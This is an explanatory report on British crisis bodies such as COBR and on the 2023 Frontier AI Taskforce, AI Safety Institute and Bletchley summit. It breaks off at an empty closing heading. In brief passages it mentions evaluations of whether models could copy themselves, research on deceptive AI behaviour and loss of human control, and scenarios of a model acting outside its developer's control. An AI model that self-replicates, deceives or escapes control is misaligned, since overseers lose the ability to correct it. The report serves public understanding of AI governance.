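# The UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and its crisis-style bodies for advanced AI risk

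## How does the British government run a crisis?

Since 2023 the British government has set up several bodies to deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The first was a taskforce modelled on its pandemic Vaccine Taskforce. In November 2023 the government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In May 2026 a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, urged ministers to form a committee like COBR, the meeting of ministers and officials that directs central government's response to an emergency. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister announced an AI Cabinet Committee.

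Much of this activity concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so a body whose remit includes frontier AI has to keep up with a changing set of systems. The designs of these bodies mostly come from arrangements that British ministers already use for floods, epidemics and terrorist attacks.

### COBR

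COBR stands for Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, which are at 70 Whitehall in London. The name also refers to the meetings held there. The Cabinet Office is the department that supports the prime minister and co-ordinates the rest of government. According to *COBR (COBRA)*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, COBR began as an emergency situation centre after a review that followed the 1972 miners' strike. The press often writes "Cobra" or "COBRA", but the origin of the final A is unclear. It may come from confusion with a Treasury briefing room A, or people may have wanted a memorable word.

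*The Amber Book* (2025), the UK government's crisis handbook, sets out the current procedure. Local police, fire services, councils and health services handle most emergencies without help from central government. If an emergency is too large or too complicated for them, a lead government department steps in. This is usually the department already responsible for the policy area, such as the Treasury for a failure in financial services or the environment department for a serious flood. COBR, the tier above, is meant for events that hit several sectors at once, exceed what the lead department can co-ordinate, or look quite unlike anything in the existing plans.

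The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to convene COBR, on advice from the Cabinet Office and the lead department. When the need is unclear, the Cabinet Office thinks it is generally better to activate COBR and stand it down later than to wait. The chair is typically the prime minister, a Cabinet Office minister or the lead department's secretary of state, and must act for the government as a whole. Ministers and officials attend from whichever departments the crisis affects, the chief scientific adviser joins when there is science to discuss, and the chair can invite devolved governments, mayors or people from operational agencies. Officials normally meet first, as COBR (O), to work out what ministers need to decide when they meet as COBR (M). Officials can also start without ministers. On 11 September 2001 the cabinet secretary, Richard Wilson, chaired COBR until ministers could get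 there, and the government used the committee to decide to close British airspace.

The Cabinet Office's COBR Unit leads preparation for acute crises and the response to them, with a round-the-clock watch for incidents, while its Resilience Directorate does the longer-term work. Government Communications' *Crisis communications operating model* refers to both. The Cabinet Office formed them in July 2022 by splitting the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in two, so older explainers, including the Institute for Government's, are out of date in naming the secretariat as the office that supports COBR. Civil Service World's *'Significant overhaul is needed'* describes a once-secret internal review that argued for a permanent crisis team. The reviewers found that officials with expertise in a region or a subject were doing work common to all crises, and that the government had no way to carry their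 experience into the next one.

### One emergency from start to finish

The WannaCry cyber attack of May 2017 shows how the system handles a fairly ordinary emergency. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to release them. It spread by itself between Microsoft Windows computers that lacked a security update released that March. The attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England, although it did not specifically target the National Health Service (NHS).

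The first trusts noticed trouble late on the morning of Friday 12 May. The alert reached the Department of Health just after 13:00, according to *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018), the official review by the health service's chief information officer. Four trusts had reported attacks by then. By 16:00 the number had risen to 16, and NHS England, the national body that co-ordinates the health service's response in such cases, declared a major incident. An hour later it joined a briefing with the Secretary of State for Health.

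Under the UK government's (2010) emergency doctrine, COBR would co-ordinate the response to a "serious emergency" with one department in the lead, in this case Health. It took most of the afternoon to establish who was in charge of what. The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, puts the decision that NHS England would lead the response at 18:45. The department had a plan for a cyber attack but had not tested it at local level. Some organisations reported the attack to the police, others to NHS England or to NHS Digital, the service's IT body. Many had shut down their email as a precaution, so central advice could not reach them that way, and staff used their own phones and WhatsApp instead.

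Information went up the chain through returns, which are short standard answers to a standard question. NHS England's emergency team asked trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the update or, if the attack had already hit them, that they had repaired the damage and could still provide emergency care. Councils sent returns to COBR stating whether WannaCry had infected them. Every council replied and none reported an infection, though some had cut their link to the NHS network as a precaution. These returns are the clearest sign of COBR's involvement. The National Audit Office's timeline of the week lists no COBR meeting.

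NHS England made the main operational decision, to secure emergency care first and then general practice, and many other people carried it out. Five trusts diverted ambulances to neighbouring hospitals, and NHS Digital sent 54 staff to hospitals. By 17 May engineers had rebuilt and updated the machines in 95% of the infected GP practices, and NHS England stood the incident down at 17:30 on Friday 19 May.

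Much of the credit for limiting the damage belongs to a security researcher outside this chain, who activated a "kill switch" in the program on the Friday evening and stopped it locking any more devices. Within the chain, NHS Digital's officials understood the weakness best, but they could only advise trusts to fix it. They had sent out warnings in March and April, and none of the 88 trusts they inspected before the attack had passed. The power to make trusts improve lay with NHS Improvement and the Care Quality Commission, and neither was primarily concerned with computers.

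The Amber Book gives a cyber attack on the health and care system as an example of a crisis that arrives with little or no notice. If such an attack reached COBR today, each department would gather reports in its own operations centre and send them to the COBR secretariat, which would merge them into a single document, the Commonly Recognised Information Picture. Under the suggested timetable from the second day, departments send their reports an hour after the secretariat's first meeting, the secretariat issues the picture an hour later, and officials meet an hour after that. A second round of reports and a second picture follow, and ministers meet seven hours after the day began. The secretariat then sends out the agreed actions very quickly, and each minister must make sure their own department carries out its share.

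All this reporting takes up the time of people who are also dealing with the emergency. Charles Clarke, home secretary during the London bombings of July 2005, warned ministers against draining the energy of key operational staff, and Andy Hayman, a former assistant commissioner of the Metropolitan Police, complained of officers "running around servicing meetings". Others have found the pressure of the meetings useful. George Eustice, a junior environment minister during the floods of 2014, thought COBR was an effective way to get the response moving when the Christmas break had left local authorities unprepared. The Institute for Government adds that a prime minister may convene COBR partly to show that they are in control.

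### What COBR can and cannot order

COBR has no legal powers of its own. Its ministerial meetings are meetings of a Cabinet committee, so their decisions bind every member of the government under the convention of collective responsibility. But binding a hospital, a company or a member of the public requires a legal power, usually one that Parliament has given to a particular minister or public body. Part of COBR's job is therefore to identify which existing powers would help, including the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, and leave their use to whoever holds them.

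Unlike ordinary Cabinet committees, which are standing groups of ministers, COBR changes its membership with the crisis. For long crises, the government has used a pair of ordinary committees, one for strategy and one for operations, as it did after the first phase of Covid-19. A taskforce is a time-limited team with one job, often with outside experts and direct access to the prime minister. Expert advisory groups supply knowledge; the best known is the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government's chief scientific adviser usually chairs. An Act of Parliament creates a statutory regulator, such as the Care Quality Commission, and gives it its powers.

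| Body | What starts it | How long it lasts | Who decides | What powers it has | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBR | The Prime Minister's Office, on advice from the Cabinet Office and the lead department | The acute phase of a crisis | Ministers, collectively | Binds ministers; no legal powers of its own | A collective decision to stand down, once the situation is stable or another structure suits it better |
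| Cabinet committee | The prime minister, on the cabinet secretary's advice | As long as the prime minister wants it | Its member ministers, collectively | Binds the whole government; no legal powers of its own | The prime minister |
| Taskforce | The prime minister or another minister | Until it has done its job, or for a set term | Its head, within limits that ministers set | The staff, money and access that ministers give it | Completion of the job, or a minister's decision |
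| Expert advisory group | For SAGE, the Cabinet Office, in consultation with the Government Office for Science and the lead department | As long as decision-makers need its advice | Ministers; the group only advises | None | Officials stop convening it |
| Statutory regulator | An Act of Parliament | Indefinitely | Its board and senior staff, within the Act | Whatever the Act grants, such as inspection or orders to improve | Parliament, normally by another Act |

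Ministers can create every body in the table except the regulator without going to Parliament, and later ministers can close those bodies just as easily. These are usually called ad hoc bodies. Their great advantage is speed, since a prime minister can have one running within days. Their weakness, which NHS Digital also had in 2017, is that they can get what they need from a private company only by agreement, or through a minister or regulator who already has the power to compel it.

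### Is AI an emergency?

COBR handles the acute phase of a crisis, so its role in AI risk depends on whether the government expects AI to cause sudden emergencies or slow change. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines acute risks as discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks have no single moment of onset, persist for years and slowly wear down the country's economy, security or way of life. The guide's examples of chronic risks are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI.

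The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. Officials assess each acute risk through a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The government classed AI as a chronic risk in the 2023 edition, according to Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk*, which put it largely outside the register's focus on acute risks. The Cabinet Office explained on its web page for an earlier edition that it left chronic risks out to keep the register usable for emergency planners.

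The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected to the 2023 classification. Its analysts pointed out that AI was missing from the acute risks even though the register described AI risks as both chronic and acute. They gave accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation as examples of sudden harms that AI could make worse.

The UK government has kept this classification in every later edition. In July 2025 it published a separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 chronic risks under seven themes. The use and capability of AI has its own entry, in the same chapter as cyber security and the dominance of large technology companies. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government kept all risks under review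 and that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It has 95 entries, counting linked scenarios. The new ones include a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and two risks to data infrastructure. None of the additions described in the government's guide is a loss-of-control scenario. AI appears as something that makes other dangers worse, because it can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and let less skilled people launch them. Officials responsible for an acute risk must also show how chronic risks such as AI contribute to it. They reason that malicious threats change more quickly than other risks, so they judge the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of others over five, but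 frontier AI changes too fast for either period.

There is a sensible case for treating AI as a chronic risk, since a hospital that loses its computers needs paper records, spare capacity and engineers whether a person or an AI system wrote the malicious code. But the choice affects COBR. Acute risks have a lead department, while the UK government deliberately assigns none to chronic risks because they cut across departments. If AI brought down a hospital network, the health department would presumably lead, as it did in 2017. If the emergency were the AI system itself, such as a model acting outside its developer's control, no department would already be assigned to lead, and the Cabinet Office would have to co-ordinate the response until the Prime Minister's Office confirmed one. In 2017, even with a lead department and a written plan, the health service took from about one o'clock until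 a quarter to seven to settle who would run the response.

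## What body did the UK create for AI risk in 2023?

At the start of 2023, no part of the British government was responsible for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Ministers planned to leave AI to existing regulators, and in March they set out this policy in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper, or formal statement of government plans. Regulators would apply light rules to how people used AI rather than to the technology itself, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

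The policy makes sense for finished products. Ben Brooks of Stability AI defended it before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that September, arguing that safety and fairness mean one thing for an NHS chatbot and another for a social media widget (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The policy is harder to apply to the models underlying such products. One general-purpose model can run both the chatbot and the widget and also help someone write malicious code, and the white paper did not make anyone responsible for examining the model before its release.

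### A taskforce and £100 million

The government had already announced a separate body that March, in an update to its foreign and security strategy. On 24 April it gave this body, the Foundation Model Taskforce, an initial £100 million. Foundation models are AI systems that can do many different tasks after being trained on huge amounts of text, images or other data. The UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, was mostly about economic growth. The money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, the first pilots in public services would begin within six months, and Britain would gain its own "sovereign" capabilities. Ministers valued safety largely because it would give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt the technology.

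On 18 April 2023, Jeremy Fleming, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the government's chief scientific adviser briefed ministers on the risks of AI at an ordinary Cabinet meeting, according to LBC's *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks* (2023). The government does not appear to have set up an emergency or COBR-style committee for AI that year. In June 2026, a peer who had served on COBR still spoke of such a committee only as a suggestion, according to Hansard (2026), the record of parliamentary debates.

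On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of three leading AI companies in Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats" and commits the three to working closely with the Taskforce. It does not mention access to their models, but TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) presents access as the main result of the meeting. According to TIME, Sunak moved the conversation from economic opportunities to risks and got each man to agree to let British officials test his company's latest models before release.

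Two people with knowledge of the meeting also told TIME that Sunak asked why the three had signed a declaration ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that all three signed that statement. But its organisers published it on 30 May, six days after the meeting, so either Sunak knew of it early or the two people conflated separate conversations.

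In June, Sunak told a technology conference in London that the companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. His officials had negotiated that wording but not the technical details, and they were still working out what it meant.

### What came from the Vaccine Taskforce

The government borrowed most visibly from the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's supply of Covid-19 vaccines, by appointing a chair from outside the civil service. On 18 June it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. He had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and had called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like" AI in a *Financial Times* article. *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, a forum post, quotes his public appeal for recruits, in which he said he had "£100m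 to spend on AI safety". Two months earlier, the same £100 million had been intended for sovereign capability and adoption.

Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. In its press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government promised him the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, so that he could make decisions quickly. His director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office and had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic.

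The Taskforce's financial arrangements were more ordinary than the comparison suggests. It had its own funding, but it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the department's most senior official, the permanent secretary, answered for the Taskforce's spending. Hogarth called it a "start-up inside government", but the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as it was by then called, confirms that it spent money under the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department.

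The two taskforces also differed in a more basic way. The government could buy vaccines from their makers, but AI companies were not selling access to their unreleased models, and £100 million would not have bought much if they had been. The government could use the money to hire people able to test the models, but it had to ask the companies for access.

### What the Taskforce did

When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by his research team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. Rajkumar had three years. The team's total was over 50 years by 7 September and 150 by 30 October, according to the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

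The team was smaller than these totals suggest. On 12 September Hogarth told the Lords committee that he had ten people with real frontier expertise, which works out at about five years each. The totals also don't measure what the researchers have produced. Hiring ten such people in 11 weeks was quick for a government department, particularly as Hogarth said private companies were offering them ten times as much to stay. Yarin Gal came from Oxford as research director while keeping his university post, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI.

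On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, citing the significant risks that the most capable systems might bring. The membership of its new advisory board reflected the same concern. Three of the seven initial members held senior national security posts, including Anne Keast-Butler, by then the director of GCHQ. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI working on making language models do what people intend. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair and one of Sunak's two representatives for the coming summit.

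By the end of October, the Taskforce had brought in 11 outside organisations for skills it lacked. ARC Evals had already tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits worked on cyber security, Apollo Research on deceptive behaviour and loss of human control, and the Collective Intelligence Project on social effects. The Taskforce was slower to get computing power. The prime minister's data science team helped with the researchers' initial needs, and the Taskforce supported plans for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer not yet built at the University of Bristol.

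Getting access to the models was the hardest part. TIME reports that in the weeks after Sunak's June announcement, the government asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which amount to the model itself. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and other governments would want them too if one had them. Officials then found they could run the tests they had planned through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake.

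Testing a model on its developer's own computers created another problem, because the developer could watch the tests. Some researchers worried that a company that knew the questions could adjust its model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, later the chief scientist of the Taskforce's successor, told TIME that testers could work around this limit by asking about a harmless virus, since a model that gives expert advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

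The Taskforce planned to show its first results on the opening day of the November summit, in ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Neither of its two progress reports from 2023 describes a completed test of an unreleased model. At the end of October, it was still working with the companies to secure the access they had promised in June. Its successor, the AI Safety Institute, announced in the third report, after almost eight months of operation, that testing of unreleased models had begun.

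### From Taskforce to Institute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and the government launched it on 2 November, the last day of the summit. The Taskforce's researchers became its first staff, Hogarth remained chair, and the advisory board stayed on. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it the mission of minimising surprise "from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute would test advanced models, do basic safety research, and share information between companies, governments and the public.

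Only the Taskforce's safety work moved to the new body. The department kept the policy work of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. These growth aims had been the Taskforce's main attraction in April, a little over six months earlier.

According to the same document, the Institute was not a regulator and would not decide regulation. It would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for whether a company released a model. Its tests had no pass mark. They were meant to inform people who did make such decisions and to give early warning of the worst risks.

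The government called the Institute permanent and promised to maintain the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the Institute could show it still needed the money. But it was still an ad hoc body, because ministers had created it through an announcement and a paper presented to Parliament, without an Act. Nor did it automatically inherit the access to models that companies had pledged to the Taskforce. The founding document commits the government only to seek the same access for the Institute.

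The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes warm endorsements from senior figures at Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The German government was more reserved and said it was "interestedly taking notice".

### Too narrow and too close?

Several critics thought the Taskforce was looking at the wrong things. Baroness Harding, who had run the pandemic's Test and Trace service, pointed out to Hogarth that his board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Mary Warnock, who led the inquiry behind Britain's law on fertility treatment, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Harding did not see how a team of only AI researchers could design good safeguards. Hogarth replied that it was a question of what to do first. He was receiving worrying briefings about cyber and biological attacks, the summit was seven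 weeks away, and he had learned from start-ups that people who try to do everything at once tend to get nothing done.

It was a fair answer after 11 weeks, and the body did broaden a little. In October it recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in testing models for social harms, and the Institute's founding document made effects on society one of four priorities for testing. But elsewhere the government was narrowing the advice it received. Before the summit, The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported that it had dismissed eight experts once meant to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms.

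Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had advised the government on AI for years and was annoyed to hear that it had no expertise. He thought £100 million was a small sum to attract so much attention when UKRI, the national research funder, had roughly £7 billion a year. He also told the committee that a central team absorbs technical knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation. This weakness matters more under the white paper's approach, which leaves AI in hospitals, banks and schools to dozens of ordinary regulators rather than the Taskforce. Brooks wanted more support for open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and less attention to a few companies around San Francisco. His own company made open models, so it stood to gain from that support.

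The Taskforce was also close to the companies whose products it was testing, as Hogarth had invested in AI firms. He took the job unpaid and agreed to sell holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, which he described to the committee as "reasonably expensive". When the committee asked for details, Sarah Munby (2023), the department's permanent secretary, summarised the process but declined to publish the signed agreement because it was commercially sensitive. In her letter, written four months after his appointment, she described measures that the department was still putting in place. Selling the shares was a safeguard, but Parliament could not verify its extent.

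The question became more awkward when Sunak and Clifford later took roles at Anthropic. Sunak became a senior adviser after leaving office. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* found no suggestion that he had made any decision as prime minister in expectation of the job. Clifford took his role in September 2026 while chairing ARIA, a government research agency, and then resigned from the agency amid concern about the conflict of interest. The Commons Business and Trade Committee's letter *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asks ministers whether their rules on such moves are strict enough. These moves are not evidence that anyone favoured Anthropic in 2023, but they do show how small the group of people was that moved between the government's AI policy and the companies.

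### Expertise before legislation

When critics said its new body had no legal powers, the government replied that powers should come later. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. But only the companies were testing their own models, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". The technology secretary, Donelan (2023), added in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that only governments could run tests that touched on national security, because these required very sensitive knowledge and could get a private tester into legal trouble.

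Fertility treatment came up as a precedent at the Lords hearing. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, noted that Britain had 12 years between the first use of in vitro fertilisation in 1978 and the Act that governed it. Hogarth thought the country had managed that change well partly because so much of the expertise was in universities and the public sector. In AI, many of the leading researchers had left universities for private companies. He thought the state had to rebuild its knowledge before it could steer AI, but Innes also concluded that it did not have 12 years this time.

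The dispute over model weights is some evidence for Sunak's case against legislating early. In the summer of 2023, government officials asked for the weights, though their tests needed only a chat window. If Parliament had legislated on their advice that June, it might have forced companies to hand over their most sensitive property unnecessarily. Officials learned what they needed after working with the models for a few months.

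But the same episode left officials believing that, without legal powers, they had to keep the companies friendly, because the companies could withdraw access at any time. Irving told TIME that this kind of relationship was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". Sunak's argument also applies much more strongly to laws that limit what a model may do, because legislators need to understand models quite well to write them. They would need to understand very little to require developers to let the Institute test models before release, since the Act could leave the technical terms to the people Hogarth was hiring.

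## What did the 2023 AI Safety Summit decide?

At the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park near London on 1 and 2 November 2023, governments agreed a declaration on AI risk, backed a scientific report and promised to meet again. A smaller group of governments also agreed with leading AI companies that states should help test new models before release, but none of the summit's agreements was legally binding.

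The UK government had set out the summit's purpose on 4 September. It wanted countries to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and find a way to work on them together. It also wanted to discuss what companies should do to make their models safer, plan joint research on testing, and showcase good uses of AI. The summit would focus on risks that the most powerful systems create or make much worse, such as wider access to information useful for a biological attack. Binding regulation was not among its goals, as Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* pointed out.

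Sunak's two representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, had about eight weeks to negotiate. Clifford explained the hurry to MPs afterwards, in evidence published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More investment generally produced more capable models, but even the developers could not predict what those models would be able to do.

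### Sunak's case for waiting

Sunak set out his approach on 26 October in a speech at the Royal Society in London. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme and unlikely cases people could lose control of it completely. He told the public not to lose sleep over this last risk, which some experts thought would never materialise. But the consequences would be very serious if it did, and he thought leaders had to act when so many of AI's own developers were warning about it.

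Sunak's argument that nobody yet understood AI well enough to regulate it gets weaker as officials learn more. But he also called the presumption in favour of innovation a point of principle, which testing would not change. When asked about regulation that day, he said that encouraging innovation had historically been the right approach for Britain, according to City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak*. A week later, his position had shifted slightly. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) reported him saying that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws.

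In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected the argument from ignorance as "overly bleak" and said it left out years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its main social and ethical risks. His objection is strong for harms such as biased decisions, which researchers had already studied in detail, but weaker for the abilities of models that nobody had yet built. Benjamin Reid of the CBI (2023), the employers' organisation, was more sympathetic to Sunak. He welcomed the speech but also wanted the government to support effective governance of the AI that companies were already adopting.

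The government published its risk assessment the same day, drawing partly on intelligence, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The main document, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, was a discussion paper for the summit. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano from the Taskforce's advisory board, but it represented neither their views nor government policy. The paper was cautious about catastrophic loss of control, the risk that worried Sunak most. A passage quoted in the forum post *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI"* calls this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", since AI systems would first have to gain some control over something important, such as military or financial systems.

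The UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The office found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, though many experts thought one highly unlikely. The experts' estimates of when AI might match people across most tasks ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, and the office noted that many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in the technology. It also warned that anyone without access to models during their development would struggle to keep track of what the models could do. This was the practical reason for seeking access at the summit, since a government that sees only released models learns about a dangerous ability no earlier than the public does.

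### Who came, and why China was controversial

Clifford had planned for around 100 guests because Bletchley Park is small, as UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported. About 150 came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 foreign governments, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 universities, academies and civil society groups. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the 40 companies and industry bodies were headquartered in the United States. The best-known guests included the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, and Elon Musk, whose new company xAI was building its own models.

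The invitation to China was the most disputed. In his October speech, Sunak acknowledged that some people wanted to exclude China, but said that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers. Others doubted that China would ever agree to anything. After China signed the declaration, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that both groups had been wrong.

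The organisers dealt with the problem by dividing the programme. The first day was open to all guests. In the programme it published in October, the UK government (2023) planned four roundtables on risk for that day, covering misuse, sudden jumps in ability, loss of human control and harm to society, followed by four on what developers, national governments, international bodies and scientists should do. On the second day, Sunak met a small group of governments, companies and experts, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met ministers from all the countries, including China.

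Aaron Bell, a member of the Commons committee, had seen reports suggesting that China had declined to sign the agreement on testing. Clifford told him there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had always meant the testing session for "like-minded" countries that already worked together on security. He also argued that China's absence mattered less than it seemed, because Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, which put the two groups in "two separate universes". Bell pointed out that this could change. Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list, but neither took part in the testing agreement. Clifford thought China was unlikely ever to join the same testing regime.

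### What the countries signed

| Result | Governments | Companies | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | None | Nothing formal; a public statement of shared views |
| Agreement on testing models | Ten countries and the European Union | Nine, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one | Voluntary co-operation, which either side could end |
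| "State of the Science" report | All the countries attending | None | Countries to nominate experts; Britain to provide the staff |
| Further summits | South Korea and France as hosts | None | A political promise |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the full text of the first of these agreements. The countries recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially worried about cyber security and biotechnology. They also agreed on a definition of frontier AI, which Clifford said had been contentious before the negotiations. The definition covers the most advanced general-purpose models and some narrower systems that could be just as harmful.

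The Declaration's commitments are modest for a document that uses the word "catastrophic". Countries "resolve" to co-operate and "encourage" companies to be open about their plans for managing dangerous abilities. Each country is to develop its own policies, which may differ according to its laws and circumstances. The Declaration sets no limits on what anyone may build and creates no body to check on progress. The only date it gives is 2024, when the countries hope to meet again. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls it a statement of intent. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked Clifford if it was binding, he replied that it was a communiqué, not a treaty, and created no formal obligations.

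The Declaration's vague wording helped to get China and the United States to sign the same text. Clifford acknowledged that the negotiators had needed to keep it fairly general, and considered China's signature a huge step forward for international governance. The two countries had not agreed on a description of these risks before, but a government could sign the Declaration without changing anything it did. New Zealand, which was on the guest list but not among the original signatories, joined in October 2024.

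### What the companies accepted

Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, but the published text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more tentative. In it, the governments "plan" to invest in their ability to test models, and to share results with other countries where they can do so safely. It states that developers are responsible for testing their own models. The governments also recognise their growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate models developed in their countries.

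That last point was awkward for Britain, because American companies had developed most of the models it wanted to test. Under the text, governments remain responsible for protecting their citizens from models developed elsewhere. But the text contains no promise by a company to hand over a model, and it doesn't specify how long before release a test should start or what should happen if testers find something dangerous.

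British officials described the deal in stronger terms. According to the Chair's Summary, the companies agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models. Clifford went further and told MPs that the companies would work with governments on tests for the most extreme risks before releasing their next generation of models. When Butler asked whether they had agreed to give full access, he referred her to the statement and said it committed them to providing the access needed for pre-release testing of extreme national security risks. The published statement includes no such commitment. The companies may well have promised more at the meeting, since Sunak thanked them in his closing speech for agreeing to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. But any such promise appears in ministers' and officials' accounts of the meeting, not in the agreement.

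Journalists were also unsure what had changed. UKTN (2023) could not tell whether the deal was voluntary or binding, while Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described it as non-binding. Perrigo (2023), TIME's reporter at the summit, noted in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that Sunak had not explained how the agreement differed from the access that three companies had promised in June. The clearest difference is that nine companies were now involved instead of three, and other governments had joined Britain. Clifford settled whether the deal was binding when he told the committee that the companies were acting in good faith but could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow".

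American developers' promises to the British government were voluntary, but their own government had imposed new legal duties on them earlier that week. On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the federal government when they trained potentially dangerous models, and to share safety test results before making those models public.

Seven companies had also published their safety policies on 27 October, just before the summit. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, heard some of them present their policies in the closed sessions. She told Computer Weekly (*AI Safety Summit Day one*) that the policies sounded very nice, but that it was "a bit like school kids marking their own homework". She also said the companies had admitted they did not know exactly what their products were doing.

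Several participants wanted to go further than the agreement. Some thought governments would eventually have to turn the voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested treating a powerful model as dangerous until its developer had shown it was safe, or testing models early in training instead of shortly before release. Someone proposed that any AI used in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. The Chair's Summary lists these ideas as matters for later summits.

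### How the summit and the Taskforce fitted together

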